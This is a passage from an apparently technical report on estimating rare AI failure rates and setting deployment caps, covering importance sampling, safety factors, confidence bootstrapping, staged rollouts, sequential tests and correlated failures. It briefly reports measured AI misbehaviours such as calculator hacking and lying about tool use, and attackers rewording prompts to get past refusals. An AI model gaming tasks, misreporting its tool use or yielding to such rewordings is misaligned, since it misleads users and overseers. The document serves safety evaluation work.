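Between July and October 2026, several research groups tried to estimate lower rates or remove some of these restrictions. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the less safe model instead of steering it. Their training rewards signs that the failure is getting closer, so it can start without examples of the failure. A penalty limits how far the new model drifts from the original.

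This method works for events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates at these low rates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

Yang and colleagues needed failures with a simple structure so that they could know the true rate, and most of these were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. Their models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the method would be as accurate for a failure such as an agent deleting a database. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights, the ratios p/q in the formula, can look normal even when the sample has missed entire types of failure. A developer can't detect this problem from the estimate itself.

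Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show how large the resulting error can be in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They studied models that write code with security flaws, such as comparing two secret passwords in a way that leaks information through its running time. In one task the real failure rate was 1.2 in 10,000, but none of the original model's failing programs appeared among the less safe version's failures, and importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low. In another task, one unusual failure appeared by chance and made the estimate 11 times too high.

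Reichherzer and colleagues' own method avoids some of these errors by using a different assumption. Safety training shifts a model's token probabilities in some direction. They shift the probabilities in the opposite direction until failures become common, and measure the failure rate there. From the same samples, they calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the size of the shift. They then extend that slope in a straight line back to the safe model to estimate its failure rate.

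With about 1,000 graded answers per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, down to rates of a few in 100,000. In the task where importance sampling was 77 times too low, the straight line was only 31% too high. The straight line did worse when the less safe model covered the real failures well, with one estimate five times too high. Its largest underestimate was about eight times too low. All of this evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code.

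Another way to avoid a misleading substitute model is to sample only from the original model, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. For example, the program might start 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and pause partway through. If two look dangerous, it copies those two until there are 50 and thins the other 98 down to 50. The dangerous group keeps its total weight of 0.02, so each copy now has a weight of 0.0004. Half of the remaining computation then goes to replies that looked dangerous, and each failure among them adds only 0.0004 to the estimated failure rate.

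Liu and colleagues prove that the average of such estimates equals the true rate even if the program is poor at recognising dangerous beginnings. But poor recognition makes the estimates vary more, so a single run can still find no failures.

An estimate of zero is a particular problem when setting a cap, because dividing by it would allow unlimited use. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that methods which search for risky inputs often return zero for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They propose a way of scoring estimators that still works when an estimate is zero and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. In their experiments on very small models, the best method depended on this penalty. A method that tended to overestimate scored best when underestimates were penalised heavily, and they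 suggest it may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare failure rates using only prompts and replies, so its method works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The researchers generate random prompts, keep those with the worst replies, try similar prompts to find worse replies, and repeat. If one in ten of the remaining prompts reaches each of four increasing levels of severity, the final rate is one in 10,000 (0.1 multiplied by itself four times), although no step required finding anything rarer than one in ten. The researchers used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies.

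The prompts are strings of tokens picked by a mathematical formula, and no user would type most of them. Eshra and colleagues say the results are reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. A developer could use the results to check whether a new model is worse than the old one, but not as the failure rate p when setting a cap on deployment.

### Dividing the cap by a safety factor

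If a developer accepts H expected failures and estimates the failure rate as p̂, the simplest cap is H/p̂. A rate that is 21 times too low makes this cap 21 times too large. To allow for such errors, the developer can divide by a safety factor, k:

N ≤ H/(k p̂).

For a failure that must not happen even once, H is the acceptable probability of failure, such as 0.01.

A method's past errors, measured as the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate, give a reasonable value for k. Of the 20 forecasts Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low. The largest ratio was 20.7, for calculator hacking, followed by 3.5 for extremist content and 3.0 for encouraging emotional reliance. A safety factor of 4 would have been enough for all 20 behaviours except calculator hacking.

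If the next forecast's error comes from the same mix as the last twenty, a factor of 4 gives only about 90% confidence, and 95% requires a factor of 21. This is because the next error has a 2 in 21 chance of being among the two largest of all 21 errors and a 1 in 21 chance of being the largest.

Suppose OpenAI had been willing to accept 1,000 cases of calculator hacking and had set its cap from the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 replies:

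| Safety factor | Cap on replies | Expected cases at the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8 million | 20,700 |
| 4 | 14.7 million | 5,200 |
| 21 | 2.8 million | 990 |

Using the largest factor keeps the number of failures within the limit, but it sets the cap too low for behaviours that replay predicts well. The forecast for lying about tools was only 4% too low, so a factor of 21 would make that cap about 20 times smaller than necessary.

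For a failure as frequent and recoverable as calculator hacking, the smaller factor is probably better. The first 100,000 replies would contain about 35 cases instead of the expected two, so the developer could lower the cap long before reaching 14.7 million replies. If the failure is unrecoverable, the developer has no such chance to correct the cap, so the factor has to be large enough from the start.

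Past errors are least informative for those failures. The 20 behaviours had real rates between 2 and 322 per 100,000 replies, so the errors in forecasting them don't show how wrong a forecast of one in a billion might be. For extrapolation, a factor of ten would have covered the error in at least 72% of Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts, but some of the remaining errors were so large that no practical factor would cover them if they were underestimates.

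Past forecast errors also may not reflect every source of error. Williams and colleagues used the same automated grader to judge replies before and after release, so bad replies that the grader misses both times don't show up as forecast errors. A developer who suspects that the grader misses half of all bad replies should double the safety factor, for example from 21 to 42.

Suppose importance sampling puts the rate of an unrecoverable failure at one in a billion, averaged over realistic queries, and the developer accepts a 1% chance that it will happen. Without a safety factor, the cap is 10 million queries, or less than six minutes of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. A safety factor of 16, based on Yang and colleagues' results, lowers the cap to about 630,000 queries. Correcting for the 77-fold underestimate that Reichherzer and colleagues found would lower it to about 130,000, or four and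 a half seconds of traffic.

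## How far each stage may expand

A cap calculated before release may amount to only a few seconds of a large service's traffic. If the system then runs without failures, the developer can use that record to argue for a higher cap. Companies routinely expand new products this way, mostly by judgement. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further use a clean record supports. In this process, which the paper calls confidence bootstrapping, a little confidence permits a little use, and if nothing goes wrong, that use supports more confidence and a larger scale. The paper's examples are fleets of self-driving vehicles, but the same mathematics applies to queries or user-weeks.

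### The confidence horizon

The method starts from a prior confidence, P, that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question, which means its failure rate is exactly zero. If the system then completes an amount of exposure T without failing, the developer can expect, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that it will complete a further kT without failing. This further exposure is the confidence horizon. The multiplier k depends only on P and the chosen probability.

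The developer doesn't have to state how likely each non-zero failure rate is, because the method uses the worst-case prior, as in the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that this prior allows only two failure rates, zero with probability P and a single rate q with probability 1 − P.

Take a horizon as long as the record itself, so k = 1. A faulty system survives the exposure T with probability x = (1 − q)^T, and survives it twice with probability x². By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the next T is also clean is

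R = (P + (1 − P)x²) / (P + (1 − P)x).

If q is high, a faulty system would already have failed, so the clean record nearly rules it out. If q is very low, even a faulty system will probably survive the next period. The worst q lies in between. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives x = √P/(1 + √P), and substituting this back gives the lowest possible value of R:

R = 2√P / (1 + √P).

For R to be 95%, √P must be 0.95/1.05, so P must be about 0.82. The most dangerous fault would then have had a 47.5% chance of staying hidden so far.

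The same steps for any k give

P/(1 − P) = k/(k + 1) × R/(1 − R) × (R/(k + 1))^(1/k).

Bishop and colleagues tabulate the results. These are their values for 95% confidence, with the last column showing how long the horizon lasts if the fleet grows steadily:

| Horizon as a multiple of the clean record (k) | Prior confidence needed (P) | Horizon in calendar time, as a multiple of the past period |
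|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 9.05 |

If the next stage involves as much use as the system has already had without failures (k = 1), that record raises the developer's confidence from 82% to 95%. If the next stage involves 100 times as much use (k = 100), the developer must have been almost 95% confident before the first day of use, so the record adds almost nothing.

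A failure rate of exactly zero is plausible for a simple emergency-braking program, but not for a language model that gives even very unlikely replies some probability. Bishop and colleagues therefore also let P be the confidence that the rate is below some very low bound. The table still holds approximately if the expected number of failures at that bound is negligible compared with the accepted risk. If the bound is one in a billion queries and the accepted risk is 5%, the developer could use the table up to about five million queries, or about three minutes of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. At that point, failures at the bound would add about 0.5 percentage points to the risk.

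Beyond that point, failure-free use alone can't lower the bound, so the developer needs other evidence. Bishop and colleagues suggest that manufacturers keep running simulations and other checks alongside real use, so that the bound falls as the fleet grows.

### Growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of exposure, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate. The fleet grows in proportion to time t, and its total exposure in proportion to t². When the horizon ends, after a further time h, the total will be k + 1 times what it is now:

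(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

With k = 5, a year of clean operation supports another 1.45 years, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

A sudden expansion can greatly shorten the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, again with k = 5, a company runs five vehicles for two years. The record of 120 vehicle-months supports another 600, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If the company then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15 months.

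Software deployments can grow much faster than vehicle fleets. If an AI product's cumulative exposure doubles every week, it reaches six times its present value in log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 weeks. The horizon for k = 5 is therefore 2.6 weeks, no matter how long the product has run without a failure.

### A ramp of one, three and nine vehicles

Bishop and colleagues also work through the start of a road test. The decision maker is 80% confident that the cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is near the average for human drivers. The decision maker wants a 90% chance of no accident in each further period, so k is 3:

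| Month | Vehicles | Clean record at month's end (vehicle-months) | Horizon (vehicle-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After the second month, the record would support 12 vehicles for a month, so choosing nine leaves some margin. If the fleet then stays at nine, the 39 vehicle-months last 4.3 months. The calculation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months. By then, cars driving 10,000 kilometres a month would have covered a million kilometres, and the expected number of accidents at the assumed bound would be 0.01.

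Risk accumulates over successive stages, but if the developer is right to be 82% confident that the system never fails, the total can't exceed 18%, however many stages there are. Treating ten stages as independent 5% risks would give a total of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. This is too high because the calculation for each stage assumes the failure rate that is worst for that stage, about 0.74/T when k = 1. That rate falls as the record grows, so no single failure rate can be the worst at every stage.

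In the road test, the total risk is at most about 20%. Most of that risk could fall in the first month, when there is no record yet and the only guarantee comes from the prior confidence of 80%.

All of these limits depend on P. If a developer claims that P is 82% when the evidence supports only 50%, each doubling of cumulative exposure carries a risk of up to 17% instead of 5%, and the whole ramp carries a risk of up to 50%.

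### What stages cannot do

A developer with no particular reason to believe in a failure rate of zero might use the uniform prior from earlier, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. After n clean queries, the chance of reaching a total of N without a failure is then about n/N. Adding a stage at some intermediate total M changes nothing, because

n/M × M/N = n/N.

The chance of going from 100,000 queries to 100 million without a failure is 0.1%, whether the developer expands in one jump or in about ten doublings. Each doubling has a 50% chance of producing no failures, so the chance of ten in a row without one is 1 in 1,024.

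Expanding in stages can reduce the number of failures after the first. In the single jump, the expected number of failures is about 1,000. If the developer instead doubles the total at each stage, counts the failures at the end and stops if there were any, the stage with the first failure will contain two failures on average. This advantage disappears if nobody notices the failures or if the developer continues anyway. If the first failure is unrecoverable, the stages don't help, since the chance of reaching it is still 99.9%.

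### A harm budget for the whole ramp

In Bishop and colleagues' method, a single failure leaves no confidence in the system, since a system that has failed cannot be free of faults. This is sensible for fatal crashes in a small test fleet, but too strict for a chatbot that occasionally misstates a refund policy. For less serious failures like the chatbot's, a developer can set a harm budget for the entire ramp and expand as fast as the budget allows.

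*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm for releasing software in stages. The company sets a budget B for harm and a tolerated chance δ of exceeding it. Harm is how much worse a measured outcome is for people who get the new version than it would have been for them with the old one. Each stage t gets a share of the tolerance, Δ_t. Before the stage starts, the algorithm finds the largest group of users that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget at or below Δ_t, given that the budget hasn't already run out.

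The chance of still being within budget after stage t is then at least 1 − Δ_t times the chance after the stage before. Multiplying over all the stages shows that the total chance of exceeding the budget is at most 1 − ∏(1 − Δ_t), so the company picks shares that satisfy

1 − ∏(1 − Δ_t) ≤ δ.

If the company splits a tolerance of δ equally across S stages, each stage's share is 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/S). For a 5% tolerance over ten stages, that is 0.51% per stage. The company can also keep part of the budget for later stages. In simulations of a feature that harmed users at first and then improved, keeping some back led to a faster ramp, because more budget was left when the feature became worth expanding.

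Li, Mao and Bojinov simulated 5,000 ten-stage releases for each of five patterns of user outcomes. The algorithm was meant to exceed the budget at most 5% of the time, and in four of the patterns it did so only about 1.2% of the time. In the fifth, the new version's effect worsened from stage to stage, and the algorithm exceeded the 5% limit because it sized each stage from earlier results. An AI developer would face the same problem if later users sent riskier queries than early users did.

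Li, Mao and Bojinov also compared the algorithm with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users based on the company's summary statistics. LinkedIn's data scientists had set their schedule without a specific budget, but it roughly matched the algorithm's schedule when most of the budget was reserved for the later stages. They suggest working backwards from a past release to the budget and tolerance it implied. A regulator could use this to estimate how much harm a developer had been willing to accept.

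The algorithm uses averages over many users, which don't suit rare failures. But the same division of risk works with failures that a developer can count. With a uniform prior and n clean queries, the chance of exactly i failures in the next m queries is about

n/(n + m) × (m/(n + m))^i,

so the chance of at least j failures is (m/(n + m))^j. A developer who tolerates H failures sets j = H + 1 and solves for m. With 100,000 clean queries and a 5% risk of exceeding the tolerated number, the next stage can be this large:

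| Failures tolerated | Growth as a multiple of n | Further queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5,300 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 29,000 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 320,000 |
| 100 | 33 | 3.3 million |

Suppose the developer tolerates ten failures over five stages, again with a 5% risk of exceeding that number. Each stage is allowed a 1.02% risk, which permits 193,000 queries in the first stage instead of 320,000. If none of them fails, the record grows to 293,000 queries and the second stage can add 567,000. If the first stage produces four failures, the developer can tolerate only six more and has a higher estimate of the failure rate, so the second stage shrinks to about 105,000 queries.

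Five clean stages would multiply the original record by 217. But under the uniform prior, the chance of that is only one in 217, so most ramps would slow or stop well before then.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that each additional failure significantly increases the testing needed before an assessor can support a reliability claim. In the calculation above, a single failure in the record cuts the growth permitted with no further failures from about 5% to 2.6%.

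### Checking the record repeatedly

During a ramp, developers look at the results every day or every minute, but ordinary confidence bounds assume that they look once, at a time chosen in advance. Suppose a developer will expand after showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. By the rule of three, this takes 300,000 queries without a failure. If one failure occurs, the developer can continue to 474,000 queries and get the same bound. With two failures the total rises to 630,000, and with three to 775,000.

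Each of these tests alone has a 5% chance of passing a system whose true failure rate is exactly one in 100,000. But if a developer tries the four tests in turn, the system has an 11% chance of passing one of them, and that chance rises with further attempts.

Statisticians have developed tests, called anytime-valid, whose error rate stays within its limit however often someone looks. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, explain them as a gambling game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is below a threshold u. After each query, the gambler's money is multiplied by

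1 + λ(u − x),

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the true failure rate is u or higher, the gambler on average loses money or breaks even. In such a game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. A developer who expands only when the gambler has $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly expanding, even after checking the balance at every query.

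The size of the bet, λ, determines how far a failure sets the test back. With λ = 1 and a threshold of one in 100,000, the gambler reaches $20 after 300,000 clean queries, as in the rule of three, but a single failure wipes out almost all the money. With λ = 0.5, the gambler needs 600,000 clean queries, but a failure only halves the money, and winning it back takes about 139,000 clean queries. A developer who expects a few tolerable failures would choose the smaller bet.

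Li, Hays and colleagues seek to bound the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure not seen before. Their method averages over many bet sizes and starting times so that testers don't have to choose them. They tried it on 4,961 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10%. The rule of three would have required only 30 sessions if no failures had occurred, but new kinds kept appearing.

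Someone also has to judge all those sessions. With an automated grader and spot checks, the method needed only 896 verified judgements, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

The guarantee holds because the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testers collect more kinds from the same source. Li, Hays and colleagues note that if this chance could change freely between sessions, past results would provide no information about the next one. A ramp that brings in different users at each stage could break the condition that failures come from the same source.

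Developers also use sequential tests to decide when to stop a rollout. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a test at Netflix that compared users of a new version of the app with users of the old one. The test took 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly and 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. Netflix's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Its engineers had also been applying that method repeatedly to catch problems early, which can produce an unacceptable number of false alarms.

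*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a similar test that Uber uses in its rollouts. In the paper's example, a feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, one stage a day, and an alert stops the rollout if an important measure gets worse. The next stage can start after a fixed time, when there is enough data to detect a problem of a given size, or when the estimated risk is low enough.

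These systems are fast because people press play or request rides many times a second. Rare failures take much longer to detect. *Anytime-valid* tests also exist for error counts, such as those in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), but they can't detect a difference until enough errors have occurred. Suppose the old and new models receive equal numbers of queries. If they are equally safe, each failure is equally likely to come from either, so the chance that the first four all come from the new model is one in 16. The chance doesn't fall below 5% until there are five in a row, when it is one in 32. After the first serious failure, a developer should stop and investigate, without waiting for statistical proof that the new model is worse.

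### Failures that surface late

To stop after the first failure, the developer still has to know about it. A playback error appears in Netflix's logs within seconds, but harm to a person after weeks of conversations with a chatbot may not appear in any log. If cumulative exposure doubles every week and failures take three weeks to surface, total exposure will have grown eightfold between the first failure and the developer learning of it.

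If exposure doubles every week and a failure takes three weeks to surface, an average of eight failures will have occurred by the time the first one surfaces. This assumes a constant failure rate and a developer who stops everything that day. In general, if exposure doubles every D weeks and the delay is d weeks, the average is 2^(d/D). Doubling every four weeks instead of every week reduces the average from eight failures to 1.7. Cutting the delay to one day while still doubling weekly reduces it to 1.1, so faster reporting can prevent more failures than slower growth.

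A delay before failures surface also makes the clean record shorter than it looks. In this example, only the exposure from more than three weeks ago, an eighth of the total, is known to be clean, so the horizon has to be calculated from that eighth. With k = 5, total exposure should be at most six eighths of its present level, so the developer has already expanded too far. With k = 1, cumulative exposure can double only once every three weeks. The harm budget needs the same correction, because otherwise the developer will treat failures that haven't surfaced yet as if they hadn't happened.

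Keeping a stage small limits the damage done before a failure is detected and the release is rolled back. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to testing software on a small share of traffic first, gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If 5% of traffic goes to it, only 1% of all requests fail. The comparison assumes that detection and rollback take equally long at both scales. That is reasonable when a fifth of requests fail, but a very rare failure may not occur at all in a small trial. Google also advises making trials large and long enough to be representative. A one-day stage can't reveal a harm that takes three weeks to develop, even if millions of people take part.

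### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, rejects expanding a deployment on the basis of accident-free miles. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that this exposes other road users to undue risk. He applies the same objection to the phased release of software updates and to arguments that start from a belief that the system is "probably perfect", such as Bishop and colleagues' argument.

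The road test above shows why the risk might be undue. In the second month, three cars drive a total of 30,000 kilometres. At one accident per 100 million kilometres, the chance of an accident would be 0.03%. The method allows a chance of up to 10%, more than 300 times as much. The 10% is a worst-case limit. The actual risk may be far lower, but an accident-free first month with one car isn't enough to show this.

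Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. Operating results would then be one part of the evidence. A near miss that contradicted an assumption in the argument would be a reason to stop expanding, even if there had been no accidents. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) had already proposed combining testing with engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a strong safety culture when deciding whether cars are ready.

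Bishop and colleagues' own conditions answer part of the objection. They don't claim that a clean record alone makes a system safe enough for large-scale use, and their method applies only if:

- neither the system nor the way people use it changes, or the developer can show that the changes don't make it less safe;
- past use is representative of future use, so that a summer of driving doesn't count as evidence about winter;
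- confidence ends with the first accident.

They think a vehicle doing a simple job in a mine or factory could meet these conditions for its whole life. For ordinary cars on public roads, they recommend the method only for the early period. Later research extends the method to updated systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists studies that carry evidence over from an earlier version when there is reason to think the new one is better. It also shows that records which count failures without distinguishing their types can lead an assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A chatbot developer whose logs label every failure "policy violation" would have this problem.

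The conditions don't answer the objection that the public bears the risk of an overstated P. To answer it, a developer needs the kind of evidence that Koopman wants in a safety case before the first stage, when no operating record exists. A safety case gives no formula for the size of the next cap, but a developer can use it to justify a value of P and then calculate the horizon. If the resulting risk to other people is still too high, the developer can expand less than the horizon allows.

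## Why AI use departs from independent trials

The formulas so far assume that queries are independent, come from the same conditions, and have the same failure rate. Real use of AI systems violates these assumptions in several ways, most of which make a cap based on a failure-free record too high.

### Copies that fail together

All copies of a model run on the same weights (the numbers that training produces), so they share every fault. An input or event that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

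Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each copy fails on average once in 10,000 days. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails per day. But the same average could come from a shared fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of making every copy fail at once:

| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day without failures | 37% | 99.99% |
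| Chance of a year without failures | practically zero | 96% |
| Failures on a very bad day | 7 (about once in 33 years) | 10,000 |

With the shared fault, the company will probably finish its first year with 3.65 million copy-days and no failures. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one failure in 1.2 million copy-days, but the true rate is about 120 times higher. The trigger had only 365 chances to occur, however many copies were running. Counting days instead of copy-days gives a bound of 3/365, or one mass failure in 122 days. That bound is valid, but too weak to support much expansion.

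Trials in laboratory tests may not be independent either. A developer who samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts has run 100,000 trials. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, these count as only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 333 instead of one in 33,000.

Correlation doesn't always make a cap too large. If the developer already knows the average rate and only wants to avoid any failure, a shared fault is better than independent ones, because the chance of a failure per day is 0.01% instead of 63%. A shared fault is much worse if 10,000 simultaneous failures would overwhelm the people who have to respond. A cap of 100 running copies would limit the damage to 100 failures, though it wouldn't make the trigger rarer.

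Copies can also fail together because they depend on the same outside service. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A Chinese account published 100 days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), traces the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud platform. The cars followed a rule to stop where they were, which caused traffic jams and several rear-end collisions. Stopping may be reasonable for one disconnected car, but it is much more disruptive when a whole fleet stops on a city's main roads.

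The size of a deployment can change the failure rate. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, as reported in Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the cars were blocking one another, and an operator that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam.

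Even a perfect record with 500 cars would be weak evidence of how 1,000 would perform if they share a support team. If the team can answer 60 requests a minute and each car sends one every ten minutes, the team can handle the 50 requests a minute from 500 cars. A thousand cars send 100 a minute, so the queue grows by 40 every minute. For shared resources like this, a developer can test the system under full load and keep the cap below the level at which queues form.

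### How a little doubt about independence can ruin a bound

Salako and Zhao calculated how much weaker the evidence from a failure-free record becomes when the assessor doubts that trials are independent. Their model uses both the failure rate and the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If this probability is higher than the failure rate, failures come in clusters. The calculation again uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs, which now include a probability that outcomes are positively correlated.

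In one example, the system passes 100,000 tests without a failure, and the engineering goal is a failure rate of one in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to one in ten, about 2,000 times higher.

Beyond some point, a longer clean record lowers the assessor's confidence, because the worst prior includes a system whose tests either all pass or all fail. If such a system has a 10% failure rate, it has a 90% chance of passing the whole series, however long. A system that exactly meets the goal has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, and a 0.005% chance of passing a million. Salako and Muhammad also found that confidence rises and then falls, using a more detailed model of the monitoring software in self-driving cars.

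If the system might have no faults, confidence keeps rising as it passes tests, but only toward a limit below 100%. For a small bound, that limit is about θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior confidence that the system is fault-free and φ is the probability of positive correlation. If θ = 70% and φ = 5%, the limit is 93%, so no clean record can bring the assessor to 95%. A few failures can raise confidence, because a system that has both passed and failed tests can't be one that always passes or always fails.

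Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be too easy or the grader may be unable to recognise the failure. Either problem can make a chatbot's test results all come out the same way, even though hardly anyone would expect it to pass or fail all its queries together. More tests of the same kind can't rule out either problem, so the developer needs different evidence, such as harder tests or deliberately planted failures that the grader should catch.

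### Records from an earlier version or a different setting

After a model update, previously measured failure rates can be too low or too high. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of hateful content in ChatGPT rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, while the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7, according to Williams and colleagues. A cap based on the old rates would have been over three times too large for hateful content and a little over half the permissible size for help with violent wrongdoing.

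For the typical behaviour, however, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. The change of model mattered more only for the behaviours with the largest variation. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the variation under one model name may come from smaller updates. A developer who restarts the count only when the name changes could miss these updates.

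The safest response to a change is to discard the old record, but this can waste a lot of relevant evidence. In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much of it an assessor can keep. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The assessor starts with these beliefs:

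- For each season, there is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 traffic scenarios.
- There is a 90% chance that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. The reason is that difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios, compared with 14% in winter.

The assessor wants to show that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the confidence to about 90%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario is worth about an eighth of a summer one.

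Further winter driving adds less and less evidence about summer, because it can't show whether summer is no worse. The exchange rate also depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, so a developer can't just multiply every old record by 0.12. The car's software stayed the same throughout, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A new language model may differ from its predecessor in ways that are harder to list than the differences between winter and summer.

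The assessor's 90% has to come from a comparison of the two settings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to measure how closely test scenarios match real conditions. They divide both into categories, such as rainy nights on urban roads, and compare the share of each category in the tests, πₖ, with its share in real use, wₖ. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

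D = ½ Σ |πₖ − wₖ|.

If a chatbot's tests are 70% coding, 20% writing and 10% health questions, while its users' queries are 50%, 30% and 20%, then D is 0.2. Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so the method gives a range for D. If the range is wide, the assessor should collect more data about real use.

A small distance D isn't very reassuring when failures are rare, because the real failure rate can exceed the test rate by up to D times the failure rate in the worst category. Suppose the test rate is one in 100,000, D is 5% and the worst category fails 1% of the time. The real rate could then be higher by one in 2,000, which is 50 times the test rate, so a cap based on the test could be about 50 times too large.

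### New users and new tasks

The mix of queries changes as a service grows, because the first users are rarely typical of later ones. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million queries from programmers and once in 100,000 queries from people asking for medical advice. If medical questions grow from 1% to 10% of use, the average failure rate rises from about one in 5 million to about one in 900,000. A cap based on the early record would then be more than five times too large, even though neither the model nor the behaviour of either group has changed.

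The developer can correct for this by keeping a separate record for each kind of use and weighting each failure rate by that use's expected share of queries. But the record for a new use may be very short. If 1,000 of 100,000 failure-free queries were medical, the upper bound on the medical failure rate is 3 in 1,000. To keep the chance of a failure among further medical queries below 1%, the developer could allow only three more. To allow a larger number, the developer would need other evidence about medical answers or a higher tolerance for failure.

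Moving to new places has a similar effect on driverless cars. As Waymo's service spread to 15 US cities, its cars kept running into situations nobody had prepared them for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Williams and colleagues say that new applications, outside tools, world events and the seasons, among other things, can change how people use chatbots. They also warn that their good results across successive GPT-5 models don't show that replayed conversations can predict the effects of a sudden change in a model's abilities. For example, if a chatbot gains the ability to send money, old conversations won't contain attempts to misuse that ability.

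### People who look for failures

Some users try to make the model fail, and a low failure rate on ordinary queries is weak evidence of how often they will succeed. Angell and colleagues showed, by rewording harmful questions, that a model that almost never answers one version of a question may often answer another. An ordinary user may never type the version that works, but an attacker can keep trying until they find it and then publish it. Because all copies of the model share the same weights, it will probably work for everyone else too.

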